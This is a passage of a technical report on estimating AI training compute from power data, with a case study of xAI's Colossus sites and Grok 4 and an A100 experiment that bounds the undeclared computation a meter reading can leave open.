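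Partial smoothing might not prevent detection. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, filtering out half of the swing near the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, while filtering out 90–100% of it at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz lowered the rate to 45–63%. They suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because a battery that cancels the rhythm has to charge and discharge at the same frequency.

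Smoothing also affects the conversion from energy to operations. Batteries lose some energy every time they charge and discharge. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes an Nvidia "power burner" mode that makes power fall more gradually when a job stops. If the chips do this by using electricity without doing useful work, the site performs fewer training operations per joule. A compute floor that ignored these losses could be too high.

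Grid rules could also give auditors better data. NERC recommends real-time power measurements at large sites. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC also wants transmission owners to install high-speed monitors that can detect oscillations. Those monitors would belong to the grid company rather than the data center's operator.

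### From detecting training to estimating compute

A detector can show that training took place without showing how much of the site's energy it used. The tracker compares each frequency with others in the same frame, so its score doesn't depend on the total load. In one simulation, classifiers flagged every recording in which training made up only half of the load. The current sensors on the H200s couldn't have measured the energy, because they respond only to rapid changes in current, not to its average level.

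The power swing is only a rough guide to the number of chips. Suppose the meter shows a 10 MW swing at a site with H100s. If each chip drops from its rated power to idle, the swing comes from about 15,000 chips. If each chip's power drops by only 30%, the typical figure in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it comes from about 43,000. Any smoothing of the swing would make the estimate too low.

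Counting the cycles doesn't give the total number of operations either. One cycle a second for 30 days means about 2.6 million training steps, but the number of operations in each step depends on the size of the model and how much text it processes at once.

Detection is more useful for finding the dates of a run. Suppose the site in the worked example used its 10 GWh at a constant load over 90 days, and a monitor detects training on only 30 of them. The site used 3.3 GWh on those 30 days. The table shows how this affects the range for a BF16 run, with MFU between 20% and 50% and a PUE of 1.0 for the ceiling.

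| Evidence | Floor (FLOP) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading for all 90 days | None | 2.5×10^25 |
| Meter reading and the 30 days with training | None | 8.5×10^24 |
| The same, plus submeters or job records that put the run's share on those days at 50–60% | 6.4×10^23 | 5.1×10^24 |

The dates alone bring the ceiling below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but this lower ceiling is valid only if the monitor didn't miss any training on the other 60 days. It also leaves out the generation of synthetic data and of answers for reinforcement learning, which looks like serving but can count toward the European total.

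A classifier that runs on every chip could provide the run's share as well as its dates, because it can estimate how many chip-hours went into training. The auditor would first have to correct for its errors. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report,

training share = (flagged share − 0.031) ÷ (0.989 − 0.031)

If the classifier flags 40% of the chip-hours, about 39% were training. If it flags 5%, the formula gives 2%, and the true share could be zero if the false-positive rate at that site is 5% instead of 3.1%. The method is therefore much better at measuring a run that uses most of a cluster than a small one.

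The auditor can put the corrected chip-hours into the chip-hour formula and use the electricity reading to check whether they are plausible. The auditor would still need the number format, the MFU, and job records to separate the run from other training on the same chips.

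## xAI's Colossus: a frontier site estimated from outside

Outsiders have neither meter readings nor job records for most frontier sites, including Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 4 model. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.) However, utility documents, company filings, news reports and satellite images show a good deal about the equipment at Colossus.

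### Chips and power supply in Memphis

xAI put its first 100,000 chips into a former Electrolux factory faster than the grid could supply them. In 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas & Water (MLGW), said that the site could use up to 150 MW, but planned to raise a nearby substation's capacity to only 50 MW at first, as WREG, a Memphis television station, reported. For much of the first year, Colossus also ran on portable gas turbines and Tesla's Megapack batteries, according to Cashiola (2026), in *The AM/DM podcast*.

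The chip and IT power figures below are estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

| Date | Chips | IT power | Grid supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 139 MW | 50 MW planned |
| February 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 278 MW | Less than 150 MW |
| May 2025 | Same | 278 MW | 150 MW |
| July 2025 | 30,000 B200s added | 340 MW | 150 MW |
| May 2026 | Same | 340 MW | About 300 MW |

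The 150 MW figure comes from an update by MLGW (2025), which was then building a substation for another 150 MW. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, concludes from satellite images that the substation is finished. Cleanview also counted 12 turbines still on site in May 2026, down from a peak of 35. The remaining 12 have a combined capacity of about 198 MW.

The chip numbers are uncertain. The Decoder reports that SpaceX's stock-market filings list only about 100,000 H100s across all its Colossus sites. But Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, reported more than 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's figure of 230,000.

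A second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its IT power at 946 MW. Its electricity has come from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there by July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW. A satellite image from the same month shows 720 Megapack batteries, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*.

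Colossus 2 is now getting a grid connection as well. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a 500 kV link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that supplies MLGW, would add almost 1 GW. Two days later, *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the site had connected. TVA has not confirmed any amount, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

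### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute combines satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how many servers it can support. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products, and calculates

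IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Where another figure was available for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it, although Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

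Three kinds of evidence give similar power estimates for Colossus 2. SpaceX's filing gives at least 830 MW of computing power once a planned expansion is complete, which Epoch AI takes to mean server power and converts to 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW, so Epoch AI infers that the expansion was finished by June 2026. But Epoch AI elsewhere puts the site at 1,246 MW, almost a third more than 946 MW. For Colossus 1, the research firm SemiAnalysis gives about 300 MW, 12% below Epoch AI's 340 MW.

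### Capacity, peak load and energy

All these figures describe capacity, the most power the equipment can draw. Peak load is the most it drew at any moment, and energy is the power it drew, added up over time. Capacity limits how fast a site can compute, but only energy limits how many operations it could have done in a given period.

News reports and forecasts often use the terms loosely. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the US electricity research institute EPRI, uses "power demand" to mean peak capacity and notes that a 100 MW data center probably won't use 100 MW around the clock. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* also distinguishes peak capacity from actual use.

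At full capacity, Colossus 1's 340 MW of IT equipment would use about 3,000 GWh a year. If the servers sat idle at 20% of their rated power, they would use about 600 GWh and do almost no computation. Satellite photographs of the cooling towers would look much the same in both cases. Drone-mounted thermal cameras can help show whether equipment is running, but only at the time of the flight.

Capacity multiplied by time gives an upper bound on energy. According to Epoch AI, the site expanded to 200,000 chips on February 17, 2025. Between then and the release of Grok 4 on July 9, it could have used at most about 950 GWh of IT energy. Under the worked example's most favorable BF16 assumptions (50% MFU, 500 W per chip and a power ratio of 1.4), that energy would allow 2.4×10^27 FLOP. The number of chips gives a tighter limit, because all 200,000 running at 50% MFU for the whole 142 days would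 have done only 1.2×10^27 FLOP. Neither calculation gives a lower bound, and both would miss any training before February 17.

### Rebuilding the estimate for Grok 4

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5×10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the training used 310 GWh. It starts from 246 million H100-hours and applies four factors:

1. At the rated 700 W per chip, the chips would use 172 GWh.
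2. Other IT equipment raises this by a factor of 2.03, to 350 GWh.
3. A PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 420 GWh.
4. Average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak, which leaves roughly 310 GWh.

The ratio of 2.03 is higher than any value in the worked example's range, but the calculation applies it to rated power and then reduces the product by a quarter. This gives 1,066 W of IT power per chip, which is within the 820 to 1,110 W measured on H100 servers, so the power assumptions are plausible when taken together.

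With the worked example's central values, 310 GWh converts to 3.5×10^26 FLOP, 30% below Epoch AI's figure. For a BF16 run with MFU between 20% and 50%, the range is 1.2×10^26 to 7.3×10^26 FLOP. FP8 would raise the upper end to 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

But the fact that 5×10^26 falls within the range is weak evidence for it, because the energy estimate isn't independent.

| Input | Value | Basis | Independent of the FLOP figure? |
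|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | Details of Grok 3's training and an assumed scale-up | No |
| Rated chip power | 700 W | Nvidia's specification | Yes |
| IT power ÷ chip power | 2.03 | General assumption | Yes |
| PUE | 1.2 | General assumption | Yes |
| Average ÷ peak power | 0.75 | Power measurements from training | Yes |

Epoch AI says its chip-hour and FLOP figures both rely largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". If xAI exaggerated the scale of the run, both figures would be too high, and so would the energy estimate. The independent inputs don't include a published meter reading from Colossus.

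xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) shows how vague these statements can be. The announcement describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a 200,000-GPU cluster, with more than ten times as much compute as before. It doesn't give the number of chip-hours or say whether "before" refers to all of Grok 3's training or only its reinforcement learning. EPRI's study notes that it is unclear how many GPUs were online when xAI trained Grok 4.

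The comparison can at least show whether the FLOP and chip-hour figures are consistent. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives an average of 565 TFLOP/s per chip. That is 29% of the H100's FP8 peak, or 57% of its BF16 peak, which is above Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%. The figures are therefore easier to reconcile if xAI used FP8.

Heavy use of reinforcement learning makes the estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP harder to reconcile with Grok 4's chip-hours. In its study of research spending, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilization for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. If each accounted for half of the chip-hours, the total would be only 0.9 to 2.4×10^26 FLOP in BF16, or 1.8 to 4.8×10^26 in FP8. xAI may have used its chips more efficiently than Epoch assumes, so the estimate could still be right. But an auditor would need to know the number format and how much of the run was reinforcement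 learning before relying on it.

### What the utility bill leaves out

Journalists obtained Colossus's electricity bills. Hardiman reports in *From partial records to massive bills* that xAI paid MLGW an average of $4.5 million a month in 2025, or about $54 million for the year. Epoch AI assumed a price of 8 to 20 cents per kWh in its cost estimate for Grok 4, and at those prices the bills would cover 270 to 675 GWh.

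The site probably used far more electricity than the utility supplied. According to Epoch AI's timeline, its average IT capacity in 2025 was about 278 MW. At three-quarters of that capacity and a PUE of 1.2, it would have used about 2,200 GWh, of which the utility would have supplied between an eighth and a third. Even if the utility charged only 5 cents per kWh, the bills would account for only about half of the site's electricity.

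The missing electricity came from generators on xAI's side of the meter. MLGW says it has no authority over them, and its meter does not record their output. Omitting that output is a more serious problem for a compute estimate than an uncertain PUE, because it can make the ceiling too low. Suppose xAI had trained Grok 4 on 100,000 chips before April 2025. The 246 million chip-hours would have taken about 102 days, and a 50 MW grid supply could have delivered at most 123 GWh in that time. Even with a PUE of 1.0, the BF16 ceiling would be 3.1×10^26 FLOP, well below Epoch AI's figure. Allowing for FP8 would raise the ceiling to 6.3×10^26 FLOP, barely above that figure.

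Changes in the bill are misleading too. Hardiman reports that usage rose in April 2025, when xAI appeared to connect fully to a new substation. In Epoch AI's timeline, the number of chips had doubled in February and didn't change again until July. The April rise may therefore reflect a switch from turbines to the grid more than an increase in computing. xAI has also agreed to cut its grid use when regional demand is high. If it switches to batteries or turbines at those times, the meter reading falls while the chips keep running.

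Batteries only store energy, so they don't raise the ceiling over a long run if the auditor counts the electricity that charged them. Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) lists 150 MW of batteries alongside 150 MW of grid power. Adding the two would overstate sustained power, because the batteries can deliver their 150 MW only until they run down.

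The site's growth also complicates the estimate. On 200,000 chips, the same run would have taken 51 days and drawn about 250 MW on average, twice as much as on 100,000. According to xAI's announcement, Grok 3 scaled up pretraining and Grok 4 scaled up reinforcement learning. If Grok 4 built on pretraining from before February 2025, its training spanned both periods, and an auditor with annual bills couldn't tell which chips did which part.

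An auditor also can't tell from the name on the electricity bill whose model the chips were training. Anthropic has used Colossus 1 since about June 2026, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. The chips can also answer users' requests, and an auditor would have to separate the electricity used for that from the electricity used for training.

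### Fuel records, permits and generator meters

Gas purchases would fill much of the gap at Colossus 1. MLGW sells the site both gas and electricity, so it may hold records of both. The auditor would need the turbines' efficiency to estimate how much electricity the gas produced. If the turbines turn 30–40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, 900 GWh of gas would yield 270–360 GWh, with the high estimate 1.3 times the low one. The auditor would also have to subtract gas used for other purposes and add any fuel from other suppliers. At Colossus 2, the turbines are in another state, so MLGW's records wouldn't cover them.

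An auditor could also estimate energy use by dividing measured emissions by the CO₂ emitted per kWh, but would need the right value for the turbines in use. Epoch AI did the reverse, multiplying its energy estimate of 310 GWh by 0.49 kg of CO₂ per kWh to get about 150,000 tons, so its emissions figure provides no check on the energy estimate.

Air permits mainly show which generators a company may install. They proved a poor guide to what was running at both Memphis sites:

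- At Colossus 1, the permit covered 15 turbines, while aerial photographs showed as many as 35.
- In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators for Colossus 2, with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW. By mid-May, none was in place. The 59 turbines that Cleanview counted there were separate, temporary units, which the state exempts from permits for up to a year.

Meters on the generators' output would be much better than either kind of record. Adding their readings to the utility's would give the site's total electricity supply without any assumption about turbine efficiency. At Colossus 2, the power travels from Southaven over dedicated lines, so meters where those lines reach the data center could cover all the turbines, even if the company kept replacing them. The auditor would still need to inspect the site for other generators. The meters would sit on private property,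 so installing them would require the operator's cooperation or a legal mandate.

### Larger runs and multiple sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 10 GW cluster of Nvidia GB200 systems, with about 3.7 million GPUs and a combined peak of 2×10^22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, the cluster could do about 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 100 times Grok 4's estimated total.

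The implied efficiency at the facility level is

(2×10^22 FLOP/s × 0.30) ÷ 10^10 W = 6×10^11 FLOP per joule

This efficiency is about a third higher than the 4.5×10^11 FLOP per joule implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, and 2.7 times the 2.2×10^11 that Olmo 3 achieved in pretraining. Part of the gain comes from number format. The assumed peak works out to 5,400 TFLOP/s per GPU, far above the 1,930 that tests on Blackwell chips reached in FP16. The calculation also treats the 10 GW capacity as the average load, or 24,000 GWh over 100 days. If the cluster drew three-quarters of that power on average at the same computing speed, it would do 8×10^11 FLOP per joule.

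At 6×10^11 FLOP per joule, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to 46 GWh. Colossus 2 could use that much electricity in about a day and a half if its 946 MW of IT equipment ran at full capacity and the rest of the building drew another 40% on top of that. For a site of this size, capacity alone can't rule out a run above the threshold.

A developer could also divide a run among several sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-center buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's 10 GW example uses 23 sites of 300 to 800 MW each, linked by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Exchanging results between the sites would lengthen the run by 5% at most. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can find enough power for them.

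In that example, each site's meter would record only 3% to 8% of the run's electricity. An auditor who treated one reading as the total would set a ceiling 12 to 33 times too low. To avoid this, the auditor would need either the developer's disclosure of every site it used or network records showing which sites had worked together.

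## An A100 experiment on how much computation a power reading leaves open

Even with a complete reading for every site a run used, an auditor can set only an upper limit on the computation, by dividing the reading by the least energy an operation can take. The reading alone gives no lower limit because there is no maximum energy per useful operation, so even a very large reading is consistent with almost no training.

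The A100s that trained BLOOM used about 0.43 GWh to do 3.9×10^23 FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues found that one further operation on an A100 can use as little as 0.51 pJ. At that rate, 0.43 GWh could power at most 3.0×10^24 operations. This upper limit is almost eight times the actual figure, but it still shows that the run stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

If a developer with the same reading declared only 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of BLOOM's total, the auditor could not show that this was too low. Performing 10^23 FLOP over BLOOM's 1.08 million chip-hours would mean an MFU of 8%, which EngGPT2's developers reported for one phase of training on the same type of chip.

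| What the auditor wants to show | What this requires | Can energy alone show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The run stayed below a limit | A ceiling below the limit | Yes, if the reading is low enough |
| The declared figure is too high | A ceiling below the declared figure | Yes, if the reading is low enough |
| The run exceeded a limit | A floor above the limit | No |
| The declared figure is too low | A floor above the declared figure | No |

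It is therefore easier to use a reading to show that a developer stayed within a limit than to prove that it under-reported. A reading far above what the declared work should have needed is still a reason to investigate, although the extra energy could have gone to idle chips or inefficient cooling rather than undeclared computation.

### Why the energy per operation isn't fixed

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power:

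P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P₀ is the overhead, the power that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. The power-only estimator on the V100s used much the same model, with fixed values for r and P₀.

But r depends on what the chip is doing. A chip calculates by charging and discharging the tiny capacitances of its wires and transistors. The power this takes is

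switching power = α × K × V² × f

where K is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. A chip that completes n operations per cycle does n × f operations per second. Dividing the power by that rate gives

r = α × (K ÷ n) × V²

The clock frequency cancels, so it doesn't directly affect the energy per operation. But a faster clock usually increases that energy because it needs a higher voltage.

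The other terms depend on the work. The number format determines how much circuitry an operation uses and how many operations fit into a cycle. The values being multiplied determine how many bits change, and the location of the data determines how far it has to move. A power meter does not measure these effects separately.

The straight-line relationship between power and speed holds for one kind of work at a time. When Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of different shapes that kept the arithmetic circuits busy, a straight line fitted well (R² of 0.99). The fit was much worse when they included multiplications that spent more time waiting for memory.

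### The range measured on an A100

To measure how much r varies, the researchers multiplied 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on one A100. They tried all 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six sets of values. Every multiplication takes 17 billion operations, so any difference in energy came from how the chip carried them out.

| What varied | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation | Basis |
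|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
| Data location | 1.04 | Measured |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed |

For each measured factor, the researchers held the other two fixed, divided the highest energy by the lowest, and took the median of these ratios. The product of the three medians, 26.5, is close to the full 24.8-fold range across the 60 combinations (0.79 pJ for INT8 to 19.5 pJ for FP32), so the three factors act almost independently. Including the assumed voltage factor would extend the range to about 40-fold.

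Knowing the number format removes most of this uncertainty. The highest FP16 result was twice the lowest, and nearly all of that difference came from the data values.

#### Data values

The values in a matrix affect power because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. With a matrix of zeros, almost no bits change, so energy use is lowest. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) finds that power depends more on how values change from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves.

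Other measurements support a factor of nearly two. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that, in the A100 test where random values drew 67% more power than fixed ones, the random values also slowed the chip by about 4%. Together, these effects raise the energy per operation by about 74%. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found no meaningful change in the time per multiplication in the other A100 test, where power changed by almost 40% (*Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*). They saw consistent trends on a V100 and an H100.

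Processing real training data probably takes an amount of energy near the high end of the range. Kimpson and colleagues used normally distributed random numbers to stand in for the values inside a real model, and processing these took about as much energy as processing values designed to change as many bits as possible. An upper limit on computation based on the data that take the least energy is therefore about twice the limit based on ordinary data.

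#### Data location

The factor for data location is small because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about 100 times as much energy as fetching it from memory next to the arithmetic circuits, but the chip spreads that energy over many operations. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger factor for work limited by memory, such as generating text one token at a time.

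The small factor also leaves out most data movement within the chip. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the energy used by a large multiplication on a B200. Reads from main memory used only 3.8%, in line with the A100 result, but all data movement together used 17.9%. Reorganizing the calculation reduced that share to 12.6% and the total energy by 5.5%. A software update can therefore change the operations per joule by several percent on the same hardware.

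#### Supply voltage

The researchers could not measure the voltage factor because their computing platform didn't let them set the chip's clock speed, which stayed within 3% of its typical value. The factor of 1.5 is therefore only their estimate for a voltage that varies by 10% either way.

*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in H200s training language models under power limits. In all 25 configurations tested, training speed fell by a smaller percentage than power, so the chips used less energy per token.

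For models that use all their parameters for every token, the percentage cut in power was typically 1.27 times the percentage loss of speed. At that ratio, a 30% cut in power would slow training by 24% and reduce the energy per token by about 8%. For fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, the ratio was typically 2.1, so the same cut in power would reduce the energy per token by about 18%.

These savings show that an ordinary operating decision, such as limiting power when the grid is under strain, can change how many operations a data center gets from each unit of energy. They don't measure the voltage factor directly. The power limit slowed the arithmetic circuits but not the memory, so jobs already waiting for memory lost little speed.

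### Predicting the energy of a known program

The 25-fold range applies when an auditor doesn't know what program is running. Knowing the program makes the energy per operation much easier to predict. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of predicting how much energy AI programs use on a B200. Assuming the same energy for every FLOP gave an average error of 5.9% and a maximum of 25%. A model that accounted for voltage and data movement reduced the average error to 0.69% and the maximum to 2.4%.

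The better model isn't much use to an auditor who has only a meter, because it needs data from the chip's own counters, such as how much data passed along each route. Liu and colleagues also had to calibrate it using data values like those in the target workload, and would need to recalibrate it for another card of the same type. For comparison, estimating operations from power gave median errors of 10–15% on the V100s.

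### Why rated figures don't give a strict ceiling

An auditor without laboratory measurements might calculate a ceiling on computation from the manufacturer's specifications. NVIDIA (2021) gives the A100 a peak FP16 speed of 312 TFLOP/s and a rated power of 400 W for the version that Kimpson and colleagues tested, which works out to 1.28 pJ per operation. The lowest FP16 measurement was 1.10 pJ, so a ceiling based on the specifications would be 14% too low.

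The specifications don't give a minimum because a chip can run at nearly the same speed on much less than its rated power when the values it processes change few bits. NVIDIA also sells the A100 as a plug-in card with the same chip design and FP16 peak but a rating of 250 or 300 W. The same calculation for those cards gives 0.80 or 0.96 pJ.

Even 1.10 pJ is too high for a strict ceiling because it includes a share of the overhead, and a chip that is already switched on needs less energy to do one more operation. To measure this extra energy, Kimpson and colleagues varied the number of multiplications in a fixed 10-second period and recorded how much the total energy rose. Each further operation used 0.77 pJ in FP16 and 0.53 pJ in INT8. After allowing for statistical error, they use 0.76 and 0.51 pJ.

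The table shows how many operations 10 GWh could power if all of it reached A100s.

| Energy per operation | Basis | Operations from 10 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19 pJ | Highest FP16 measurement | 1.6×10^25 |
| 1.28 pJ | Specifications | 2.8×10^25 |
| 1.10 pJ | Lowest FP16 measurement | 3.3×10^25 |
| 0.76 pJ | Further FP16 operations | 4.7×10^25 |
| 0.51 pJ | Further INT8 operations | 7.1×10^25 |

The auditor could lower the figures in the last two rows by first subtracting the least overhead energy the chips must have used, but would need to know how many chips were switched on and for how long. All the figures are for chips running at normal voltage. If the voltage were 10% lower, each operation would use 19% less energy, and every figure in the table would rise by 23%.

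The earlier ceiling of 2.5×10^25 FLOP for 10 GWh on H100s isn't strict either, because it assumed that the chips achieved at most 50% MFU and drew at least 500 W each. Those limits are reasonable for an ordinary BF16 training run, but they aren't physical limits. To get a ceiling that holds for any workload, an auditor would have to measure the H100's lowest energy per operation in each number format, as Kimpson and colleagues did for the A100.

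### Defining the undeclared computation a reading can't exclude

In practice an auditor usually has a declared figure to check as well as a reading. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ask how much computation could have taken place in addition to the declared work without making the energy total implausibly high. They call the answer β and express it as a fraction of the machine's capacity:

β = most undeclared operations consistent with the reading ÷ machine capacity

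Machine capacity is the number of operations the chip could do over the period at its peak speed in the declared number format. For an A100 running FP16 for a day, it is 312×10^12 operations per second × 86,400 seconds, or 2.7×10^19 operations. If β were 0.5, the power reading couldn't rule out another 1.35×10^19 operations.

The definition assumes that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the declared work took place in the declared format. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so the auditor needs separate evidence for it. If both assumptions hold, the declared figure is the floor, and β measures how far the ceiling lies above it.

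#### The energy limit

The declared work could have used a range of energies, because the auditor doesn't know its exact energy per operation or the chip's exact overhead. The auditor has to accept any reading up to the top of that range. If the declared work actually used an amount at the bottom, the difference is energy that the auditor can't account for. Dividing this difference by the lowest cost of a further operation gives the most undeclared operations it could have powered:

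undeclared operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE₀] ÷ r_extra

Here D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy that each of them could have used, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and r_extra is the lowest cost of a further operation. Dividing by the machine capacity gives

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_extra + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_extra × H)

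where h is the share of capacity that the declared work took up, H is the peak speed in the declared format, and ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power.

For FP16 work on the A100, r_high is 2.19 pJ, r_low is 1.10 pJ and r_extra is 0.51 pJ. The overhead ranged from 62.9 W, before any program had started, to 96.2 W just after heavy work. Widening this range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error gives a ΔP₀ of 41.2 W. With these values, the energy limit is about 2.14 × h + 0.26.

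The limit rises with h because each declared operation adds uncertainty about how much energy was used, which increases the amount of energy the auditor can't account for.

#### The capacity limit

Further operations also take time on the chip. The declared work needs at least a fraction h of the period, even at peak speed, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. The most that the chip could do in the remaining time is

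capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

where γ is the peak speed in the fastest format that the undeclared work could have used, divided by the peak speed in the declared format. INT8 is twice as fast as FP16 on an A100, so γ is 2. This is also why β can exceed 1, since the machine capacity counts operations at the FP16 speed.

β is the smaller of the two limits because any further work needs both energy and time. The table shows how they change with the amount of declared work.

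| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

β is highest, at 1.16, where the limits cross at 42% of peak speed. This is a problem for an auditor because large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed. For a run that declared 40% of capacity, β would be about 1.11. The actual number of operations could then be anywhere from 40% to 151% of capacity, or up to 3.8 times the declared figure.

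### Between 0.41 and 1.16

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound on the uncertainty. The calculation sets every unknown to the value that leaves the most room for undeclared work, though a real chip may not be able to combine those values. It also uses published peak speeds. At the speeds the researchers achieved, INT8 was only 1.25 times as fast as FP16, and the worst case would be 0.91. If the auditor knew that all the work on the chip used FP16, the worst case would be 0.66.

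To find out how much of the uncertainty is real, the researchers compared pairs of 10-second workloads on another A100. Both workloads in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did extra operations. The workload with extra operations had to pass the auditor's test, so its total energy could not exceed the other workload's average by more than three standard deviations.

| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Further operations, as a share of capacity | Total operations ÷ declared operations |
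|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 | 2.9 |

In the pair at 10%, the average energies were 1,291 J and 1,279 J, a difference of 0.9%. The workload that did 2.9 times as many operations used slightly less energy, so even a perfect meter couldn't have shown which workload did more operations.

The result at 21.6% only just passed the test, as the most energy-intensive repeat was below the threshold by 0.86% of the average. For the same amount of declared work, the formula gives a β of 0.72, so the demonstration accounts for a little over half of the calculated uncertainty. The true worst case is somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

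### What would reduce the uncertainty

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how much β would fall with additional information. Each row in the table keeps the conditions from the rows above it. The third column applies to a run declared at 40% of capacity.

| Condition added | Worst-case β | Highest possible total ÷ declared total | Can an auditor meet the condition today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in FP16 | 1.16 | 3.8 | Not with a power meter alone |
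| The auditor repeats the declared work and measures its energy | 0.34 | 1.7 | No, because this also requires the operator's clock speed |
| Any further work costs at least as much per operation as a measured language-model layer | 0.071 | 1.15 | No, because a power meter can't identify the work |
| The chip had a program and its data loaded throughout | 0.059 | 1.12 | Only as an assumption about the chip's state |

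#### Repeating the declared work

The auditor could rerun the declared work to measure how much energy it needed, which would remove most of the uncertainty about data values. The fall to 0.34 assumes the energy per operation on the auditor's hardware is within 0.05 pJ of the operator's. This is plausible for identical chips, since the measurements agreed to within 2–3% on three other A100s. The researchers didn't test chips with different firmware or cooling.

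If the gap were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54. A gap of that size is realistic, since the 12% difference between water-cooled and air-cooled V100s would amount to about 0.2 pJ for a typical FP16 operation on an A100.

The auditor would also have to repeat the work at the same clock speed, because the voltage depends on it. If the auditor didn't know the clock speed, β would stay at about 1, and repeating the work would achieve almost nothing. The chips could report their clock speed, the facility could fix it, or an antenna near the rack might detect it. According to Kimpson and colleagues, auditors can't yet use any of these methods. For that reason, and because they didn't measure the voltage factor, the researchers give no separate β for an auditor who knows the clock speed and data location.

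#### Assuming a higher cost for further work

The largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption rather than a measurement of the operator's chips. The energy figure of 0.51 pJ per further operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, the researchers converted most of the arithmetic in one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to INT8 and ran the layer in two configurations on data from real text. Each further operation used at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much as with zeros.

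This is more than any FP16 multiplication in the earlier tests, even though most of the arithmetic used INT8, which uses less energy per operation. The extra energy probably goes to moving data and to other steps a real layer performs between multiplications, which don't add to the operation count.

A β of 0.071 is valid only if further work resembles one of these two configurations, or if the auditor has other evidence for the same minimum energy use. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation requires this much energy.

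#### Narrowing the overhead

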